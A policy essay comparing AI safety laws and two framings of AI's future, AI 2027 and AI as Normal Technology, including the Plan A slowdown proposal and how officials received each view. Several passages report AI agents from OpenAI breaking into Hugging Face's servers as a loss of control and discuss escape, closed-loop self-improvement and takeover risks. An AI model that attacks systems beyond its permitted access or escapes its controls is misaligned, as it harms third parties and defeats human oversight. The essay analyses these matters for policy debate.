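California has gone further than most governments with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar aims and a 72-hour deadline for reporting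 incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

Federal AI policy in the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 that President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them. Members of Congress introduced several bills that summer. One of them, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI #179 Part 2*, is the AI Kill Switch Act, intended for models that have escaped their safeguards. An executive order from December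 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order can't repeal a state law by itself. Overriding state law with federal law, known as pre-emption, requires an act of Congress or a valid federal rule.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is voluntary as well. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

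The table compares the shared list with these rules. The entries for California and New York describe the laws as their governors signed them.

| Shared policy | Status | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Developer transparency | Law | California requires public frameworks and model reports; New York follows in 2027; in the EU, most safety information goes to the regulator |
| Independent audits | Mostly voluntary | California requires companies to describe their use of outside evaluators, but not to hire any; the EU code expects outside evaluation, with exceptions |
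| Whistleblower protection | Law, but narrow | California's act protects staff who work on critical safety risks; EU whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act |
| Safe harbours for researchers | Voluntary | The EU code covers outside evaluators to whom a company gives access |
| Government capacity | Law in the EU, voluntary at the US federal level | The EU has its AI Office; the 2026 US order relies on companies' cooperation |
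| No autonomous control of critical systems | No general ban | The AI Act requires human oversight of some high-risk systems; the US and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should decide on the use of nuclear weapons |
| Spreading AI through the economy | Government programmes, no general duty | Governments fund and promote adoption |
| Watching for secret self-improvement | Partly law | California receives summaries of companies' risk assessments for internal use |

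Independent audits are the largest gap between what both teams want and what the law requires, since American companies can mostly decide for themselves whether to have them. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still proposing audits as a principle for future legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's other principles, including a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement and evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's.

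### How much a company should disclose about automated research

If a company released nothing for six months while AI took over most of its research, neither side would let it stay silent. Their joint statement says that information about capability trends, control techniques and safety incidents must reach the public quickly. But the two sides need to know different things, so they could easily support different laws.

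In a September 2026 note, Narayanan argued that the human bottleneck in AI research is a good thing because it keeps people in control. People don't have to supervise every task, but they need enough points at which they can step in, and "full" self-improvement could remove those points. He therefore considers a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, a better target for regulation than the computing power used in training or the amount of harm a model could do. To enforce such a rule, an inspector would mainly need a record of which decisions people had made and which results nobody had reviewed, and might not need to see the algorithms.

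The AI 2027 authors also need to know promptly how fast the research is going. California's law lets companies report on internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, the research speed-up from AI rises from 5 times to 25 times in about four months. At that rate, it would grow about 3.3-fold between quarterly reports. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the effects take years to reach the public, quarterly reports are frequent enough.

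They also have different reasons to overrule a company that withholds information for fear of helping competitors, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. Under the normal-technology view, a government could treat this information like other trade secrets and let a regulator see it in confidence. Kokotajlo wants it published partly because that would help competitors, since he fears one company could gain too much power. But he proposes publication as part of an international deal. Without a deal, publishing the best methods might speed up the race he wants to stop.

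After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated for six days and published a 91-page report. Platformer points out that nobody had required OpenAI to make that much detail public. California's law wouldn't have guaranteed public disclosure either, because incident reports go to the state in confidence, and a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Both teams could support a stricter rule requiring companies to notify an inspector within days when AI begins making major research decisions without human approval, but they would probably disagree about how much the public should see.

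### Plan A

Kokotajlo answers the disclosure question in full in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that his organisation, the AI Futures Project, published in July 2026. The announcement calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen led the work on the scenario. Alexander contributed some writing but chose not to be a co-author, partly so that he could discuss the plan more freely.

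The scenario gives the United States five options:

- **Plan A:** agree with China on a slowdown that each country can verify.
- **Plan B:** slow down somewhat while also slowing China against its will, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes.
- **Plan C:** slow down by a few months, using up the American lead.
- **Plan D:** race as fast as possible.
- **Plan S:** shut down advanced AI development.

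Plan A depends on knowing where advanced AI chips are. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, few companies can design or make them, so the two governments could jointly control the supply of new ones. The governments would use sales records and the enormous size of data centres to find existing chips, then move them to licensed sites that both countries inspect. The team estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

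Data centres that only answer customers' questions would stay as private as they are today, but the connections between their chips would be limited, making the centres very inefficient for training. Data centres that train models or do research would have to publish everything they do. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that publication would let anyone check whether companies were following the rules, help scientists study alignment, and make it easier to notice a regulator treating one company unfairly. It would also help companies in other countries catch up.

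The two governments would then raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI roughly matched the best human experts, and use large numbers of these AIs, under strict control, to work on alignment. Even with AI development slowed, Kokotajlo expects AI at that level to grow the economy so fast that governments would limit growth to one doubling a year.

Alexander gives several reasons not to go even more slowly. Arms-control agreements tend to break down, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let small groups train dangerous AI on hardware that is easy to hide. One of the countries might also be running a secret project on the missing 1.5% of chips.

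Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that ten times the computing power makes research about three times as fast, roughly a square-root relationship. A secret project with 1.5% of the chips would therefore work at about an eighth of full speed (√0.015 ≈ 0.12), and a takeoff that would otherwise last a year would last about eight. The team itself estimates more than a decade. But a secret project could copy every method the open data centres published, so the plan's openness makes cheating more useful as well as harder to hide.

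A broken agreement would be dangerous because, by the same rule, research could go ten times as fast if the world had built 100 times as much computing power by then. A one-year takeoff might then last about five weeks. Plan A would therefore fit the new data centres with switches that let either country destroy them. Kokotajlo also suggests a cruder method, in which China builds its data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each could easily seize the other's in a conflict. He considers seizing data centres less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at them.

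### From a slowdown to a pause

The team has since changed its mind about where to begin. In the scenario, almost nothing important happens until the United States and China make a deal. In August, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret this. He now thinks serious domestic regulation may be easier to pass and would make a deal with China more likely. By then, after the Hugging Face break-in, he had raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%.

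He was also encouraged by *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies eventually signed. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The AI Futures Project wants to go much further. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, dated 1 December, Lifland (2026) called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. He argued that the government should then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. Companies should resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race. They should then move as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

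Lifland was answering Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable but says he would stop if he believed nobody could build AI safely. According to Lifland, Amodei seems to think a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

The size of that lead is disputed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States' real advantage is about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. By Kokotajlo's rule, nine times the computing power makes research about three times as fast. American companies could then work at a third of their maximum speed and still match China's. That would stretch one year of research into three, far more than a few months but probably still less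 than Lifland wants.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that restrict who may build or obtain powerful AI. They argue that such policies concentrate the market in a few companies and make society less resilient, because one flaw can affect nearly everyone if they all depend on the same few models. They would rather governments invest in defences and encourage open models, which anyone can download and modify. They acknowledge that open models would help if AI is normal, but could release a superintelligence that nobody controls if it isn't.

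Alexander doubts that having more developers helps a government respond to an emergency. He says that a government tightening sanctions on terrorists after an attack would find this easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. He is right that a few banks are easier to give orders to, but the failure of one of them does more damage, and limiting such damage is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience.

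Alexander also says AI as Normal Technology's description of nonproliferation is a straw man. He doesn't recommend banning open models while leaving companies alone, and thinks hardly any safety group does. He expects company models to become dangerous long before open ones, so he wants governments to regulate the companies and sign treaties with each other. He thinks this would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment, and might even help open developers compete.

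Plan A supports part of his answer, since it would make public the AI research that companies now keep secret. Buterin, who worries about concentrated power, called it much friendlier to open-source AI than other proposals. But the plan would put nearly all advanced chips in licensed data centres and cap what anyone could train on them. Even if these rules treat open developers and companies alike, they restrict who may build powerful AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

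Their argument that governments shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of contested beliefs would also apply here. Naam makes a harsher version of this argument in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. He accepts that Plan A's authors want to prevent authoritarianism, but says their controls on computing would produce it and would violate the spirit of the US constitution's protections for speech and privacy. Mowshowitz replies that Naam compares the plan with a future in which fast AI development goes well, when whether it would go well is the point in dispute. Naam does support third-party audits, so even people who reject Plan A completely can support some of the policies on the shared list.

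Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have commented on Plan A by name. They came closest in the November 2026 announcement of their new research organisation, where Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle to change. They are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics share this belief and rely mainly on slowing the growth of AI capabilities to keep society safe. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want institutions to adapt. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years, so they would ask how to make trials faster.

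The criticism fits Plan A's economic forecast, in which output doubles every year even while AI stays at human level. It is less convincing against the slowdown itself. Mowshowitz thinks the forecast may be too optimistic, but that the case for a deal would hold even if growth were much slower, because loss of control doesn't depend on how fast the economy adopts AI. A slowdown would also give institutions more time to adapt.

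The two sides may be closest on AI self-improvement. Narayanan's September note and Amodei's proposed speed limit are both meant to stop AI research from becoming a closed loop, and Kokotajlo calls letting AI improve itself at full speed "really dangerous". A law requiring people to approve each important step might satisfy Narayanan, but it wouldn't satisfy Lifland, who wants a pause now, while people still direct the research.

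## How policymakers received and used the two framings

Only governments can pass the disclosure laws that both teams want or negotiate the deal with China that Lifland wants. Both documents have reached people in government, but their influence there is easy to overrate. Reading a document, citing it, adopting its framing and acting on it are separate degrees of influence, and an official can stop at any of them. Officials can also reach a similar view without seeing either document.

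The table shows how far the public evidence goes in the main cases.

| Who | When | Document | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD Vance, US vice president | May 2025 | AI 2027 | Read it and mentioned it in an interview |
| David Sacks, White House adviser | August 2025 | AI as Normal Technology | Some similar conclusions, no citation |
| Sriram Krishnan, White House adviser | After the forecast moved later | AI 2027 | Complained about the change |
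| World Bank | 2025 | AI as Normal Technology | Gave Narayanan a hearing |
| Aalborg University, Denmark | Undated | AI as Normal Technology | Teaches the framing |
| Donald Trump, US president | September 2026 | Neither | Talks of "super intelligence" as a prize |

### What Vance said about "the paper"

On 15 May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published a conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). His next guest was Vice President Vance. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," and added that he hadn't listened to the podcast. He didn't name the guest or the paper, but Douthat had just described his last guest as prophesying imminent AI-driven doom, so Vance almost certainly meant AI 2027.

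If Vance had read AI 2027, it hadn't persuaded him about the economy. He said that new technology usually makes workers more productive rather than replacing them. He gave the example of bank tellers, saying that there are more of them today than when the cash machine appeared and that they do slightly different work. He thought truck drivers might get more sleep and spend their time on the last stretch of a delivery. When Douthat remarked that this was a slow forecast by the standards of the debate, Vance agreed.

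Much of what Vance said is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *AI #117*, Mowshowitz (2025) calls the bank teller example a "zombie argument" because it fails once AI can also take the job that the displaced worker would move to. In their later joint statement, the two teams agreed that Vance's point holds until strong AGI arrives and that Mowshowitz's holds afterwards.

On security, Vance sounded more like AI 2027. He said people could very soon be living in a world without cybersecurity, where bank accounts were no longer safe. Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might be "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI. The committee in AI 2027 faces the same dilemma over Agent-4, but Vance didn't necessarily get the idea there, since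 Washington had been thinking about technology as a contest with China for a decade.

People who wanted a pause disagreed about how to interpret the vice president's answer. Some thought AI 2027 had failed if he still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. Others were encouraged that he treated one as conceivable, though there is less reason for encouragement because Douthat brought up the pause. The vice president's honest "I don't know" did not adopt the scenario's framing or commit the government to anything.

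Vance took a different direction in September 2026, when he told a Christian podcaster that there was "spiritual dark energy" around some AI practices, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). Axios contrasts his unease about treating AI as a person with the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation and data centres. He had voiced a similar worry in Rome, that teenagers would come to find people less satisfying than chatbots. That is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor say about AI companions than to anything in AI 2027.

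### Sacks and the normal-technology argument

David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was the official who sounded most like *AI as Normal Technology*. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) dates his best-known statement to 9 August 2025, two days after the release of GPT-5. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints it in full.

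Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." He said doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, pull far ahead of the others and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, five American companies kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability.

Much of the post fits AI as Normal Technology. Sacks expected many specialised products to solve "last mile" problems. He thought people would still have to set AI's goals, give it context and check its output, so he considered predictions of mass job losses overhyped. He also expected a major role for open models, which he said offer 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost. He feared corporate and state power combining more than he feared a single dominant AI. But the post doesn't mention the essay, its authors or the phrase "normal technology", so the overlap doesn't show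 that he had read it.

Sacks also reasoned differently from Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow effects because people and organisations adapt slowly. That would remain true even if one company pulled far ahead. Sacks argued from the current state of competition between companies, which the next release could change. He acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". The state of competition also wasn't much evidence against AI 2027, where AI doesn't take over research until 2027, though it did count against the large lead that the scenario gives one company.

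Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, endorsed the post and said that GPT-5, though a pleasing model, was if anything evidence against the extreme scenarios. A month later, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected that kind of inference. They asked how reliable people's evidence could have been if one product update changed their view of AI's whole trajectory.

Sacks differs most from *AI as Normal Technology* on what to do. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune (2025) summarised as an alleged billion-dollar plot by effective altruist billionaires. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could cost the country the AI race (Bove, 2026). Narayanan counts on that distrust to keep companies and the government from handing power to a superintelligence, so someone who accepts the argument that people will keep control of AI has good reason to want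 a wary public.

Sacks had left his post by May 2026 but still had influence. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) report in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* that Trump abruptly postponed an executive order on AI that month after Sacks passed on the industry's concerns. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, pointed out that much of Trump's own movement favours regulating AI. By June the president had signed an order for a voluntary framework. Sacks clearly changed what the government did, but the accounts attribute the change to company lobbying and not to any theory of how technology spreads.

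Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to have the government own 50% of AI companies is also not evidence that AI 2027 shaped legislation. The scenario made no policy recommendations, and a senator can want public ownership because he dislikes concentrated wealth, whatever he expects of superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks opposed the bill but conceded that it appealed even to conservatives. He blamed AI executives, who he said had hyped the technology's enormous risks without explaining its benefits.

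### A later forecast treated as a cancelled one

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, reacted sharply when Kokotajlo moved his predicted dates later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had criticised AI 2027 from the start, described Krishnan as angry that he had been "sold a bill of goods" (Marcus, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*). So at least one White House adviser had taken the forecast seriously enough to mind when it changed. His irritation is understandable, since the authors never thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive in the year in their title.

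Marcus concluded too much from the change. He told readers they could rest more easily, and wrote that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, which still left a substantial chance of AGI before Trump leaves office in January 2029. An official who would have prepared for even odds of AGI by 2028 shouldn't stop preparing because the median moved by two years. The forecasters have since moved their dates earlier again, so anyone who relaxed in 2025 because of their forecasts would now have to start worrying again.

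Marcus also claimed that the United States had built its entire national policy on the idea that AGI was near, and that many of AI 2027's talking points had become Washington's. The timing suggests that the scenario had less influence than that. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that both the Biden and Trump administrations acted as "chief enabler" of American firms in a race to AGI. One of its sources, an Ezra Klein interview headlined "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", was published on 4 March 2025, a month before AI 2027.

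The administration's main policy document also does not depend on a date for AGI. America's AI Action Plan, from July 2025, declares a race for "global dominance" in AI, but the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* describes its 103 recommendations as near-term goals that the government could conceivably carry out, not "vague future modelling". At a conference that September, Krishnan said the race was about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). A country could compete for customers in this way even if superintelligence were impossible. This goal fits an account of technology in which diffusion matters most, though Krishnan wanted American products to spread and Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to adapt well to whatever they adopt.

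Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, handles the uncertainty better. In a PBS interview he described several possible worlds and asked what policy each would need. In the first, true superintelligence is close, AI invents new capabilities by itself, the losing country finds it hard to catch up, and China is racing as hard as the United States. AI 2027 takes place in roughly this world. Sullivan noted that the heads of major American AI companies would say it is the real one, but he treated it as one case among several. It is useful to separate these conditions because a government could believe that superintelligence is near and still doubt that the first country to build it would keep its lead.

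### How "normal" became "boring"

Press coverage of AI as Normal Technology picked up in August 2025. Within about a month, the New York Times ran three opinion pieces that discussed it in depth: one by Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu, one by David Wallace-Wells, and one by Klein. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Xu argued that Silicon Valley was so taken with AGI that it was neglecting uses for existing AI. The New Yorker contrasted the essay with AI 2027. The Economist ran the headline "What if artificial intelligence is just a 'normal' technology?"

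The word "just" in that headline reflects the reading that Narayanan and Kapoor have worked hardest to correct. They wrote in September 2025 that they did not mean "nothing to see here, move along", and that unpredictable social effects make AI a more serious challenge for policymakers, who can't rely on forecasts or prevent every harm. The misreading persisted even so, and when Kapoor spoke at an Internet Archive event, the host introduced his subject as "plain old, boring, normal technology". Others understood the point, including Thompson (2026), who wrote in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the two had never claimed AI was boring or unimportant, and who treated whether AI is normal as the question underlying the whole argument.

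AI as Normal Technology does not oppose all AI regulation, though a legislator could take "normal" to mean that no action is needed. A review on Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend recent work, explains that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose only safety laws they consider overly aggressive, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Their argument leaves room for laws on harms that AI causes now, among which the review lists misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage.

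Narayanan took the full argument to the World Bank's development conference in 2025, in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*. He used radiology as one example in his economic case. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The profession is now projected to grow for decades, and Narayanan said this didn't seem to be because anyone had found an ability at which radiologists still beat AI. He suggested that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and that radiologists know more than AI experts about what AI can do for radiology.

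He advised governments to promote diffusion rather than innovation, and to fund what becomes more valuable as automation spreads, such as AI literacy, worker training, open data and energy supply. He also warned them against both hasty adoption and runaway bureaucracy. Countries can follow this advice without ever training a leading model, for example by digitising their records, so it is more practical for most of the World Bank's borrowers than anything in AI 2027, where the United States and China make nearly all the important decisions.

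In a slide on catastrophic risks, Narayanan told the conference in 2025, "We have work to do but we're on track." Since the Hugging Face break-in, he and Kapoor have had less confidence in AI companies' precautions. An official who remembers only that talk will have heard a more reassuring message than Narayanan would give now.

The World Bank asked to hear the argument, but that doesn't show that the argument has influenced its lending. The best evidence that people have adopted the normal technology framing comes from business. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the company strategists who welcomed the essay already thought about AI in much the same way, but hype had made them doubt themselves, and the essay gave them a coherent case for their approach. It seems mainly to have strengthened a view they already held.

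Narayanan and Kapoor also have direct access to legislators. They took part in briefings for the Senate and House AI caucuses in 2024 and answered a request for information from two senators in 2025. Kapoor testified on AI capabilities and safety to a California Assembly committee on 27 October 2026. But the congressional briefings came before AI as Normal Technology, so their access owes at least as much to earlier work as to the essay. Kokotajlo's team has also drawn attention from people who write about law and policy, and Lawfare's podcast has interviewed both him and Kapoor.

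### Europe and China

European officials have expressed views close to each document without citing either. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year." Mowshowitz quoted her in AI #117 and complained that her main response seemed to be a more flexible budget. Her timeline was even shorter than AI 2027's, but the remark shows that an official can accept such a forecast and still draw almost no policy conclusions from it.

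In Denmark, a course on AI governance at Aalborg University treats the choice between the framings as a practical one. If AI is normal, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing regulations, and if AI is exceptional, it may need entirely new institutions. That is a sensible way to put it to students, but the course summary also attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor the view that existing institutions are sufficient to keep AI under human control. This overstates their confidence, since they say that gaining AI's benefits will require painful choices and that institutions often need reforms that are hard to achieve. The required reading may not correct the impression, because it includes only the parts of their essay on the speed of progress and on policy, and leaves out the parts on how people would keep control and what could go wrong.

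In Britain, the uptake has been mainly in the press, with long treatments in Prospect and The Economist.

Chinese media have followed AI 2027, and one news site covered the forecasters' November 2026 revision in detail, but Chinese policy may be closer to the normal-technology view. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the New York Times that it is hard to call the American and Chinese efforts a race because the two countries want such different things from AI. He also discussed how China uses AI in everyday life, how people there see America's fixation on AGI, and why the United States needs to deploy more AI itself. If Chan is right, AI 2027 misjudges one of its two main governments. That wouldn't mean Chinese policymakers got the idea from AI as Normal Technology, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves credit the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who had already analysed competition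 over AI in terms of the gap between inventing a technology and spreading it.

### Military AI

AI as Normal Technology leaves out military AI because such systems involve classified capabilities and have their own dynamics. This is a serious omission for government readers, since armed forces buy AI directly from the companies that build it, and Alexander counts the military among the few adopters whose speed of adoption matters.

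Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, argues that military AI is a normal technology too. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he had already compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine and said it was not itself a weapon. On this view, an invention brings little advantage until an army or navy changes how it organises, trains and fights. For example, Britain had the first true aircraft carrier in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies used carriers far more effectively in the Second World War.

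This is a good argument against Alexander's assumption that military adoption will be fast, but it is much weaker as reassurance about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators, customers, courts and journalists to punish careless uses of AI, but few of these groups can see inside a classified programme. A general who fears that the enemy will automate first also has a reason to accept errors that a hospital wouldn't. Kapoor doesn't contradict himself by being alarmed about military use of AI, because a technology can spread slowly through an army and still put an unreliable system close to a weapon.

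### "Super intelligence" at the United Nations

In September 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, and that whoever wins it "wins". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that safety dominated public debate about AI that month, after the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

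Trump used AI 2027's central term, "superintelligence", but reversed its warning. In the scenario's race ending, neither country wins. He also applied the word to systems that companies already sell, whereas AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology both use it for something that doesn't exist yet. If officials adopt his usage, a law about superintelligence could cover ordinary chatbots, or people could mistake a real warning for advertising.

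The administration's policy had hardly changed, and so far the events of the autumn have affected its vocabulary more than its framing. At a summit in New Delhi in February, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, recalled that Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the conversation about AI "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The speech in September was about winning a race, as the Action Plan had been fourteen months before. In November the United States stayed out of the Paris Call.

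Sinha doubts that such a month changes much for long. By Sinha's count, alarm about AI safety has surged at least once a year since an open letter called for a pause in 2023. Sinha also thinks the vocabulary does harm no matter who uses it, and objects to reports that OpenAI's agents went "rogue" or "broke out", because such words describe software as a mind and distract lawmakers from how it works. This is fair criticism of Trump's rebranding but less helpful about the break-in itself. A regulator who avoided every metaphor would still have to find out why the agents attacked another company's servers and what would have stopped them.
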